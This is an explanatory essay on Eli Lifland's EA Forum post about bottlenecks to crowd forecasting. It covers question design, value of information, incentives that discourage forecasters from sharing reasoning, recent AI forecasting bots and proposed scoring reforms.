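# Eli Lifland's "Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting"

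## The post and its argument

"Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting" is a post by the forecaster Eli Lifland on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates from many people and combining them into one forecast. Lifland suspected that the method could help with large, unclear decisions, such as which causes to fund or how to prepare for advanced AI, but he knew of few cases where it had. He attributed this mostly to three bottlenecks: important questions are hard to write, forecasters spend little time on them, and forecasters have reasons not to share their reasoning.

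### How crowd forecasting works

Good Judgment Open (2021), a website where members of the public make forecasts, ran a question on how much cargo the Port of Los Angeles would handle in November 2021. The question specified that cargo would be measured in TEUs, a standard unit of container volume, and that the port's own published figure would determine the answer. It also gave the January 2021 figure, 835,516 TEUs, as a starting point. Forecasters divided their probability among several ranges and could revise their forecasts until the end of November. The port's figure fell between 800,000 and 900,000 TEUs, which made that range the correct answer. A question's resolution is the point when the answer comes in and scoring can begin.

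Suppose three people had given the winning range 50%, 60% and 85%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to average them, which gives 65%. Platforms often use a median or give some forecasters more weight, and they display the result as the community forecast. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The three people score 0.25, 0.16 and 0.0225, an average of about 0.144, while the 65% forecast scores 0.1225.

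That improvement comes from arithmetic. With squared errors, the members' average score equals the averaged forecast's score plus the variance, which measures how widely the members' forecasts spread around their average (here about 0.022). So whenever the members disagree, the averaged forecast scores better than they do on average. It doesn't always beat the best member, and in this example the person who said 85% did far better than the crowd. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

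Charles Dillon and a forecaster who goes by SimonM analyzed Metaculus data and found that accuracy rose with the number of forecasters, but only slightly beyond ten or so, as Sempere (2021) reported in *Forecasting Newsletter*. Sempere wondered whether about ten is the most people who can usefully coordinate in a comment section.

Forecasters can also update their forecasts as news arrives. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, gives the example of a Russian missile programme in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*. If reports of funding cuts come out, forecasters can lower the probability that the programme will be completed that year, whereas a survey from two months earlier would already be out of date.

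Lifland had used three forecasting platforms, which are websites that host questions, collect forecasts and score them. Metaculus covers almost any subject, and on numerical questions its users draw a probability curve instead of choosing among ranges. Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, set up the narrower Foretell to forecast technology and security. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) described a pilot based on three scenarios for the AI industry and for tensions between the United States and China. Foretell later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

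Some early evidence suggested that Foretell's crowd added something. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* compared the crowd with projections from past data on a small sample of 16 resolved questions. The crowd's mean error was 0.34 on a standardised scale, against 0.56 for the projections. But the crowd did better on only half of the questions, so its advantage must have come from large misses by the projections on a minority of them.

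All three sites poll people for probabilities, and the platform decides how to combine them. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or PredictIt, people trade contracts instead. A contract might pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents means roughly a 60% probability. Traders' views are weighted by how much money they trade. In principle, money moves from traders who are often wrong to those who are often right, who can then move prices more.

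Markets have their own distortions, though. The November issue of the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) described Replication Markets, which paid out $142,000 for predictions about which scientific papers would replicate. One of its most successful traders found that guessing where the price would go next paid better than giving an honest best estimate. The trader also complained that the project lacked the compounding of winnings that is supposed to make markets work. Lifland wrote mainly about polls but noted that markets share many of their features.

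### Lifland's record and the history of the post

Lifland began forecasting on Metaculus in March 2020, drawn in by questions about COVID-19, and joined Good Judgment Open and Foretell a few months later. In his July 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he reported ranking ninth on the overall Metaculus leaderboard. He attributed this to trying to predict on nearly every question for about a year, so the rank reflects how much he forecast as well as how accurate he was.

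His other results are harder to attribute to volume. On Good Judgment Open, his Brier score was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for comparable forecasters. The site adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Foretell reported relative scores, which compare a forecaster with others on the same question. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. The RAND Forecasting Initiative still lists his scores of about −0.13 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022, −0.19 on whether the chipmaker NVIDIA would acquire its rival Arm, and almost exactly zero on whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea.

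He also competed in a team, Samotsvety, with Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the three won Foretell's 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runners-up. They won again in 2021 with −2.43 against −1.039, and the platform's own group of professional forecasters finished slightly above zero. So Lifland was criticizing the platforms' incentives even though he did well under them.

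AI later became Lifland's main subject. His posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, appear under the name elifland and include a review of arguments that power-seeking AI could end humanity, and Samotsvety's forecasts of AI risk. In April 2025, he and several co-authors posted *AI 2027* there, a widely read scenario of how superintelligent AI might arrive.

"Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting" started as a draft outline. Lifland, who posts on the EA Forum as elifland, shared it on his page of informal notes there and said he had decided not to clean it up. One reader told him that it would make a reasonable full post without changes, and that more people would see it that way. Lifland replied that it had attracted more interest than he expected, and he later added a note saying he had turned it into a post.

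Another reader, Lizka, asked Lifland what kind of decision he had in mind, since his examples seemed to range from one person's career choice to US pandemic policy. Lifland agreed and said he would edit the examples. In revising, he also narrowed his definition of impact by adding the word "directly", and moved the willingness of decision-makers from the start of his argument to the end.

The post is more likely to date from late 2021 than from 2022, the year some references give. Lifland links to Sempere (2021), *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, which GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates to 22 October 2021. That link is weaker evidence for the earliest possible date, since an author can add a link after publication, but Lifland also praises the researcher Michael Aird's work on a Metaculus nuclear risk tournament that Sempere listed as new in his October 2021 newsletter.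 The latest possible date is firmer, because Lifland, Glover and Yagudin (2022) cited the finished post in a footnote to *Impactful Forecasting Prize for forecast writeups on curated Metaculus questions* on 4 February 2022.

### From a forecast to a decision

On Lifland's definition, a forecast has impact to the extent that it directly affects an important decision. He judged importance by the standards of effective altruism and gave four examples:

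- which causes 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, should recommend that people work on
- how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, should divide its grants within global health and development
- whether AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, should prepare more for a fast or a slow "takeoff", meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable
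- what the US government can do to reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic

A platform could not host any of these as a question, because nobody can look up the right division of Open Philanthropy's grants on a given date, as they can the cargo at a port. Somebody first has to find a narrower question that will resolve and whose answer would shift the decision. Under the definition, even an excellent forecast of container traffic has no direct impact unless it would change an important decision.

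Lifland broke the route from forecast to decision into three conditions and attached his bottlenecks to the first two.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes questions whose forecasts will affect important decisions | The crowd gives good answers that nobody needs | Creating important questions |
| The forecasts are accurate and trustworthy enough | The forecast misleads the decision-maker, or the decision-maker sensibly ignores it | Getting forecasters to spend time on important questions; getting them to collaborate |
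| Decision-makers are willing to use crowd forecasts | A good forecast goes unread | None: Lifland doubted that this was the main obstacle within effective altruism |

Meeting two of the conditions does not make up for failing the third. Suppose an alignment research group would move half its staff to short-term work if it came to believe that takeoff would be fast. If the platform's questions are about benchmark scores that both the fast and slow camps expect, the forecasts give the group no reason to move anyone. If the questions do separate the camps but thirty people have each spent five minutes on them, the group would be unwise to reorganise around the result. If the questions are good and the forecasts careful, but the group's director ignores crowd forecasts, the staff stay where they are.

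Simple arithmetic shows why Lifland looked for bottlenecks. Let *a* be the chance that a question bears on a decision, *b* the chance that its forecast is then good enough, and *c* the chance that the decision-maker then uses it. The chance of a direct effect is *a* × *b* × *c*. With made-up values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 (Lifland gave none), this is 8%. Making every decision-maker willing, so that *c* is 1, raises it to 10%, while doubling the share of relevant questions raises it to 16%. If *c* were 0.1 instead, making every decision-maker willing would help more than doubling the share of relevant questions. Much of the later disagreement with Lifland is in effect about the value of *c*.

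The conditions also influence one another. Lifland conceded to Lizka that more organisations would be interested if there were a clearer path from important questions to high-quality forecasts to decisions. The shortage of willing users may therefore partly result from weak questions and careless forecasts, so improving those could also attract users.

The table lists accuracy and trust together, but a community forecast of 70% may be well founded without giving an official any way to tell that it is. This is why Lifland lists collaboration under the second condition. When forecasters publish a rationale (the written reasoning behind a number), other forecasters can catch its mistakes or borrow its good points, and an outsider can judge whether anyone thought about the problem. Time matters because some questions take hours or days of reading before a person has anything to add.

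### What the post leaves out

Lifland presented all this as his best guesses and rough thoughts. His evidence came mostly from taking part in tournaments and reading question pages, and he called his criticisms of particular projects personal impressions that he would be glad to see refuted. He did not count decisions or compare organisations that used forecasts with those that did not. He also told Lizka that he was not a user of forecasts and had not interviewed people who were. His evidence is therefore good on how forecasters behave but much weaker on what organisations do with forecasts.

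He also set aside the possibility that forecasts slightly improve many small decisions, which he thought less promising than changing a few large ones. He treated two other benefits as secondary: practice can improve forecasters' own reasoning, and a track record can help employers and grantmakers vet people.

Lifland discussed both at greater length a few months later. When he and his colleagues announced their prize, they argued that forecasting improves and demonstrates judgment and research skill, teaches people about the world and helps them find collaborators, and said they had benefited in these ways themselves. Will Aldred replied that would-be researchers had other good ways to build skill, such as summarising papers or writing book reviews. Lifland largely agreed. He thought it 90% likely that one of the alternatives was the better choice in most cases, and only 25% likely that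 forecasting was the best option more often than any other single activity. One of his arguments for forecasting was that a leaderboard makes it fun and easy to start.

Lifland's own career illustrates the value of forecasting for vetting. A commenter on his retrospective urged him to present his forecasting record better because it would make *AI 2027* more credible. The record could do so even if the questions behind it had never changed a decision.

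The bottlenecks look less serious the more weight one gives these benefits. Training judgment, or finding out who has it, requires many questions that resolve soon, and a question about port traffic works as well as one about pandemics. A platform full of minor questions could succeed by that standard. Lifland's complaint depends on his view that most of the expected value of crowd forecasting comes from direct effects on important decisions. He states this view in the post without estimating the value of the alternatives.

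## Choosing questions that could change a decision

The value of information from a forecast is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they see the forecast before deciding. It depends on the decision as much as on the forecast.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an organisation must choose between option A, which is worth 100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and option B, which is worth 30 either way. The organisation thinks the event is 50% likely, so A is worth 50 on average and the organisation picks it. Now suppose it can first consult a well-calibrated forecast that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. At 90%, A is worth 90, so the organisation still picks it. At 10%, A is worth 10, so the organisation switches to B and gets 30. The average of 90 and 30 is 60, so the forecast adds 10 to the expected value.

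If the forecast is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, it adds nothing. A is then worth 40 or 60, more than B's 30 in both cases, so the organisation picks A either way and still expects 50. To be useful, the forecast must have some chance of falling below 30%, the point where the two options are equally good. If B were worth 45, a 40% forecast would make the organisation switch to B, and the same question would be worth 2.5. With B at 30, even perfect foresight adds only 15, so the organisation should never pay more than that for a forecast.

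### Lifland's marks of a useful question

Lifland's post contains no such arithmetic, but most of his advice about questions fits it. He listed five features that he thought went with impact:

- The question targets a crux, a disagreement whose settlement would have a clear path to changing what someone does.
- The decision at stake is important by the standards of effective altruism.
- The question resolves soon, other things being equal. It is hard to reward good forecasts of distant events. Quick answers also teach forecasters where they went wrong and help stakeholders see whom to trust.
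- Generalists can do well on it fairly quickly, because hardly anyone will do the work of a research report from scratch to make one forecast.
- It calls for judgement and not a formula. Where past data is plentiful, statistical models already give useful forecasts. People have more to add when data is thin or there is good reason to expect a trend to break.

He had also seen questions go wrong in four ways. Some mostly required forecasters to extend a trend, as he thought many in Metaculus's AI progress tournament did, and he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answers. Others weren't built around a near-term disagreement, so nobody knew what to conclude when the answer came in. Some were so distant or abstract that he wouldn't trust a forecast without its reasoning, such as a bare date for transformative AI. And some needed more expertise or time than forecasters had. Lifland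 thought of the crowd as pooling opinions about existing research, so forecasters can weigh two published reports on AI timelines against each other but won't write a new one.

The complaint about trends combines two claims: that a crowd adds little to a formula, and that even a good answer would change nothing. The early Foretell result, in which the crowd's average error was smaller than that of projections from past data, bears on the first claim. CSET measured how far each of 16 quantities departed from its projected path, relative to the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For trade between the United States and China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the crowd missed by about 0.3 interval widths and the projection by 0.5. The crowd tied with the projection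 on five questions, lost on three and won the rest.

So people can improve on a trend line, probably because trends break often. Twelve of the 16 quantities departed from their projections by at least 30% of the interval's width. On some questions, though, forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting. The crowd also wrongly expected the Department of Defense to spend more on AI than the projection implied. This evidence doesn't address Lifland's second claim. A better estimate of trade volumes matters only if somebody would act differently at $510 billion than at $635 billion.

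Lifland's criteria for a good question also conflict with one another. Whether AI takeoff will be fast is an important question partly because the answer is years away, but by the time it resolves, it will be too late to prepare. Cruxes between specialists tend to be technical, so generalists can't forecast them quickly. Judgement should beat a formula in new situations with little data, but amateurs also have the least to go on there. Lifland qualified his preference for near-term questions with "all else equal", but other things are rarely equal. The practical solution is to find a nearer, simpler question that can stand in for the big one, and most of his proposals are methods for doing that.

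### From a disagreement to a question

The first method starts with two people who disagree, such as Lifland's hypothetical pair whose median dates for transformative AI are 2030 and after 2100. A question-writer asks each what they expect to see soon that the other doesn't, looks for a double crux (a question whose answer would shift both their views), and words it precisely enough to be resolved. The crowd's forecast immediately gives them an outside opinion on something concrete, and the resolution later gives evidence about whose worldview is better.

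Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the first person gives 80% to some milestone in automated AI research by the end of next year, and the second gives 20%. An onlooker who started out trusting both equally should put 80% of their trust in the first person if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If both had said 90%, the onlooker would learn nothing from the outcome about which of them to believe. Many benchmark questions have that problem. In a later tournament on existential risk, forecasters expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on them was not a crux in disagreements about AI's impact.

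Lifland also wanted organisations to break a decision into sub-questions and give the suitable ones to a crowd. Foretell had done this with stakeholders on the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley, and had asked about one measurable part of it, Department of Defense spending on AI contracts. The organisation names its decision, lists what it depends on, and picks out the parts with checkable answers. It should also decide beforehand how it will use each forecast, a step Lifland thought organisations should make explicit. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a less demanding exercise for individuals. They can put their own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a problem and see the result, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building one.

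Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. Metaculus later added them to its site in pairs. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives an example in which forecasters estimate the chance that Google's parent company, Alphabet, declines if the rival search engine Bing reaches at least 5% of the market, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much Bing's share matters. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. Pairs also help with self-defeating forecasts. For example, a government that believes a forecast of a deadly outbreak may prevent it, which makes the forecast look wrong. Forecasting deaths both with and without a given set of measures avoids this problem.

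Conditional forecasts don't establish cause and effect, however. If governments impose lockdowns mainly when an outbreak is already bad, forecasters may correctly expect more deaths with a lockdown than without one, even if lockdowns save lives. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that no wording of a conditional market's resolution rules can capture the causal claim people usually want.

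Early-warning questions, which Lifland suggested for pandemics and nuclear weapons, fit the arithmetic above most closely. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* describes one design, in which forecasters privately track the chance of an existentially threatening pandemic in the next month or year and alert trusted decision-makers, such as Open Philanthropy, when their combined estimate passes a preset threshold. This threshold corresponds to the 30% in the example if it was chosen because a different action becomes better at that point.

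The simplest proposal is to state in the question itself which decision it serves and who disagrees about it. If the writer can't do this, the question probably has no value of information. Lifland praised Feeding Humanity, a Metaculus project with the Good Food Institute, for trying to help with an organisation's actual decisions, but he wanted to know which questions would affect which decisions, and how.

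### A trial of better question-writing

Lifland wished there were a field that studied how to create impactful questions. The closest thing to a test of his advice came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate. A separate team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with full resolution rules.

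Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if the event happened or didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's expected effect on belief. A question scores low if the event would transform someone's view but will almost certainly never happen. For comparison, they took the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two existing platforms.

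Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

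This is decent evidence for Lifland's view that writing questions deliberately works better than relying on whatever a platform attracts, but it is weaker than a ninefold gap sounds. Eight people made the ratings, many in under a minute, and nobody can check until 2030 at the earliest whether the raters will change their minds as they predicted. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since people had mostly written them out of interest in the events themselves, not as clues to extinction.

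A bigger limitation is that McCaslin and colleagues define value of information as the expected change in someone's belief, whereas the earlier example measured the improvement in a decision. The forecast that came out at 40% or 60% would score above zero on their measure, even though the organisation would choose A either way. Their method finds cruxes about extinction, but someone still has to work out how extinction risk bears on a particular choice.

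The results also suggest that double cruxes are hard to find. Superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical of the risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the more worried experts also put weight on whether AI systems were aligned. A question's wording can even change the direction of an update. Experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had already deprived many people of basic rights or services by 2030. One reader objected that such a warning might lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. In another study by the institute, where the warnings involved mass deaths or great damage, worried participants did expect the risk to fall.

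The method took more than 20 interviews and over a year to produce 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for especially valuable, well-funded topics.

### A few large decisions or many small ones

Lifland preferred changing a few large decisions to slightly improving many small ones. He expected impact to follow something like a power law, in which a few cases supply most of the total, and he doubted the value of many small improvements for three reasons. First, some decisions matter far more than others. Second, every question takes a lot of work, however small the decision it informs, because someone has to word it carefully and enough reasonable people have to forecast on it. He wasn't optimistic about reducing that work. Third, he had trouble seeing how most Metaculus questions would affect even a minor decision.

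Sempere had tried to measure this by scoring a random sample of 200 Metaculus questions on how directly they might change a decision (0 to 4), how well they suited forecasters (1 to 4) and how widely the subject mattered (0.5 to 5), then multiplying the three scores. He thought questions like the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics changed nothing. He rated the question of whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070 nearly as low, since hardly any reader could influence it. One commenter disagreed, comparing such forecasts to a map that marks traps, which is useful even to someone who can't disarm them. That seems right, so Sempere probably scored some large geopolitical questions too low.

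Ten of the 200 questions got the maximum score of 80. Sempere assumed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each of these were worth $2,000 a year. At the same rate, about 91 of the 1,818 Metaculus questions with more than ten predictions would be that good, and forecasts on them would be worth roughly $182,000 a year. He assumed that this was 80% of the total value, which would make the total for all the questions about $225,000 a year. That leaves about $45,000 for the other 1,700 or so questions, or about $26 each.

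Both the $2,000 and the 80% are assumptions, so the estimate can't confirm Lifland's power law. But it does show how much a question's worth as a forecasting target depends on the cost of forecasting it. If a typical question is worth $26 a year, it doesn't justify an hour of a skilled person's time, let alone the time of thirty forecasters, though it might be worth having a machine forecast it.

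### What cheap AI forecasts change

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive suggested in 2026 that AI may soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. The price has already fallen that much. Alexander paid $8 for an AI system to forecast whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it took five minutes. He estimated that human forecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Metaculus reports in *AI forecasting in 2026* that the makers of the 15 best bots in one survey spent about $1.40 per question.

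Bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters in accuracy too. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which means they gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported a score of −0.26, a gap of about a quarter of one percent, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

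Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the first time, one ranked above them on questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms. The institute has to extrapolate because the human forecasts date from 2024, and it planned a new round for the autumn. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

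"Traditional" is an important qualification. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench's market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database can answer. Metaculus's contest also leans toward questions of this kind, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Good Judgment's clients bring new situations with little data. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but Lifland also thought human judgement was most useful under these conditions. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the things AI has yet to prove itself on, and Lifland's proposals rely heavily on them. When two systems gave Alexander 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, he disregarded the numbers because the question was outside the range the systems were probably good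 at.

Even so, Lifland's argument from fixed costs is much weaker now. At $8, a forecast can be worth buying even for a decision with little at stake. AI agents can also write the questions. One research team used them to produce 1,499 questions and judged about 96% of them clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus. More important, a cheap forecaster lets the person making the decision ask about it directly. A grantmaker can ask about a particular grant, attach confidential documents and get an answer the same afternoon, without having to attract thirty forecasters to the question.

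Making forecasts cheaper does not address Lifland's remaining objection, that most questions have no way to influence any decision. A system can write a thousand well-worded questions about car deliveries without finding a crux. In the example at the start, the organisation gains nothing from even a free forecast if the only possible results are 40% and 60%.

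## Getting forecasters to spend time and share reasoning

Even a question that could change a decision is of little use unless forecasters work on it and explain what they find. Lifland described two projects where he thought forecasters had done neither, and he wouldn't have trusted the resulting forecasts as a substantial input to an important decision.

Forecasting AI Progress was a tournament by Open Philanthropy and Metaculus with $50,000 in prizes. Lifland thought it might be the best-funded effort of its kind, yet each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. Few of them commented at first. The organisers then required three comments from each participant, but most were brief and uninformative. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, attribute the rule instead to too few forecasts in the first round. Lifland also pointed to a question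 where the community forecast hadn't fully adjusted to record-breaking scores by AI systems.

The other was a set of animal welfare questions that Neil Dullaghan wrote on Metaculus for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that could have acted on the answers. Each question drew 25 to 45 forecasters, and Dullaghan seemed to have written most of the comments. Lifland suspected that most forecasters were skimming the page and making small adjustments to the community forecast, in a field where background knowledge matters a lot.

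### How much a crowd of 30 can tell you

Thirty forecasters are probably enough if all of them have thought about the question. Accuracy on Metaculus seems to rise only slightly beyond ten or so forecasters. When one analyst drew random groups of different sizes from the site's busier questions, the variation in the groups' scores fell a lot as they grew to about 30 people, but little after that.

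You can't tell from the number of forecasters on a question whether they have spent time on it. Suppose five people study a question and settle on 80%, while the other 25 see a community forecast of 50% and enter that. The average is 55%, but the median, which is closer to what Metaculus displays, is still 50%, so the research has no visible effect. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who copy the crowd also tend not to update their forecasts, which makes the community forecast slow to respond to news.

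The count also doesn't measure how good the forecasters are. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) summarises research suggesting that forecasters' skill matters more than how the platform collects or combines their forecasts. The standard way to find good forecasters is to pose 100 or more questions, wait six to nine months and keep the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a large government-funded tournament, put its best forecasters into elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd, along with training, incentives for rigorous thinking and better aggregation.

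Small elite groups look less impressive in Metaculus data. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared forecasts from the five to 30 people with the highest reputation scores on each question to forecasts from everyone who had answered it. The small groups were almost never more accurate on average, and the top five did worse than the rest of the crowd. Metaculus's formula, which gives more weight to people with good records but still counts the others, did best in most comparisons. However, the reputation score partly reflects participation, and a small group's forecasts become outdated sooner than a large crowd's. Unlike Tetlock's elite teams, the selected forecasters also hadn't worked together. The comparison is therefore evidence against discarding most of a crowd, but not against the value of skill.

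Comment counts are even weaker evidence, because Lifland argues that forecasters who have done the work keep quiet about it. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reported in 2024 that the Brier score on Metaculus's AI questions was 0.182, compared with 0.11 across the site (always saying 50% would score 0.25). That fits Lifland's suspicion about the AI tournament, but AI questions may also be harder. To settle this, someone would need to know how long each forecaster spent on a question and whether spending more time improved the forecast.

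### Why quick forecasts win

Lifland spent several months predicting and updating on every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half, to climb the leaderboard. He later thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth instead. Most platforms gave every question roughly equal weight, although he thought some were orders of magnitude more important than others.

Suppose a quick forecast takes 15 minutes and earns 2 points, or 8 points an hour. Ten more hours of reading about one question might add 10 points, or 1 point an hour. As long as there are new questions to answer, the extra reading is a poor use of time for anyone who wants a high rank. The platform would have to multiply that question's points by eight for the reading to earn points at the same rate as quick forecasts.

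Forecasters can earn some points without forming an opinion. Sempere and Lawsen thought that someone who entered the Metaculus median on every question "with no thought" could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also proved a related result for platforms that score people by how much better they do than the average forecaster. In the earlier three-person example, the averaged forecast of 65% scored about 0.022 better than the three people did on average. A newcomer who knows nothing and copies the 65% gets the same advantage.

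Platforms that instead rank people by their average Brier score discourage them from forecasting on uncertain questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip any question where the true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer would be expected to make their average worse. Many of the uncertainties that matter most to a decision-maker fall in that range.

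Lifland's main remedy was to give important questions more weight in rankings or prizes. People would disagree about which questions were important, so Michael Aird suggested that platforms explain how they decide and keep separate leaderboards for particular tournaments or causes. Forecasters could also rate how much a question bears on a real disagreement. Good Judgment uses another model, in which organisations pay for forecasts on particular questions. Willingness to pay is a reasonable sign that an answer matters to someone, but it misses questions whose answers would help many people a little, because no single organisation has much reason to pay for them.

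Heavy weighting has a drawback that Lifland didn't discuss. If a few questions decide a tournament, the result depends a lot on luck. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds and competed with about 30 others on five questions. When forecasting honestly, this person finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by pure chance. Misstating the uncertainty on two of the questions raised that to 17.3%. The gain from distorting a single question shrank considerably once there were about ten questions. Organisers would therefore do better to run a tournament of a few dozen important questions than to give three of them enormous weights.

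Recruiting more forecasters would also increase the total time available. Lifland favoured doing some of this, but he thought it easier to redirect existing effort and wanted to fix the incentives before bringing in more people. He also suspected that very good forecasters were scarce. Larger crowds bring only small gains, which supports his view, and cheap AI forecasts strengthen it because bots can now supply the quick guesses.

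### Why forecasters keep quiet

When Lifland explained his reasoning on Metaculus, the community forecast tended to move toward his own. He considered himself altruistic but also competitive, and he found himself staying silent.

If forecasters are scored relative to the crowd, sharing reasoning that improves the crowd's score reduces their lead by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster says 80%, the crowd says 50% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.25, so the forecaster leads by 0.21. If the forecaster had posted a rationale that moved the crowd to 75%, the crowd would have scored 0.0625, and the lead would have shrunk by 0.1875 to 0.0225.

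Metaculus used a score of this kind in tournaments in 2022. On a question that resolved "yes", the score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the community median. A forecaster at 80% scored about 0.69 if the median was 40%, but only about 0.06 if their explanation raised the median to 75%.

Sempere and Lawsen checked how often the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters commented on the questions they predicted. One did so 60% of the time, but the other nine ranged from 0.7% to 21%. A top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that not sharing was better for them. The low rates don't prove that incentives are responsible, because writing comments takes time even when nobody is competing. But people who share for altruistic reasons will tend to fall behind those who read their comments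 and stay silent, so few sharers may end up at the top of a leaderboard.

Forecasters have some incentives to share their reasoning. Other people may find a mistake in a published argument, which helps its author. Withholding an explanation also doesn't fully hide what a forecaster knows, because on Good Judgment Open and Foretell, an unexplained forecast of 100% from someone with a good record suggests that they know something.

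Lifland thought cash might be needed to get people to spend time on important questions, but it also gives forecasters more reason to keep their reasoning to themselves. It could also encourage them to mislead one another. In July 2017, Delphi Analytica published a suspect poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing at 70. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider deception an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but thought that might be only because the platforms were small.

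Prizes for the top few places also give people a reason to misstate their probabilities. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters competing for one prize, which goes to the better score. The first thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports 95%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

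The lottery gets forecasters to report honest probabilities but not to share their reasoning. With two contestants, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half their lead in score. In the example of 80% against 50%, the better forecaster has a 60.5% chance of the prize if the event happens. If they persuade their rival to move to 75%, their chance falls to about 51%. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used a lottery, partly because organisers don't want chance to pick the winner.

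### Ways to reward sharing

Lifland's first suggestion was to score people on what they add to the group, for example with Shapley values. Suppose forecaster A alone would cut the crowd's error by 0.10, B alone would cut it by 0.06, and together they would cut it by 0.20. If A joins first, A adds 0.10 and B adds the other 0.10. If B joins first, B adds 0.06 and A adds 0.14. Averaging the two orders gives A 0.12 and B 0.08, which sum to 0.20. Each scores 0.02 more than they would alone, because they split the extra 0.04 that comes from working together. Helping the other person therefore no longer lowers a forecaster's own score and may raise it.

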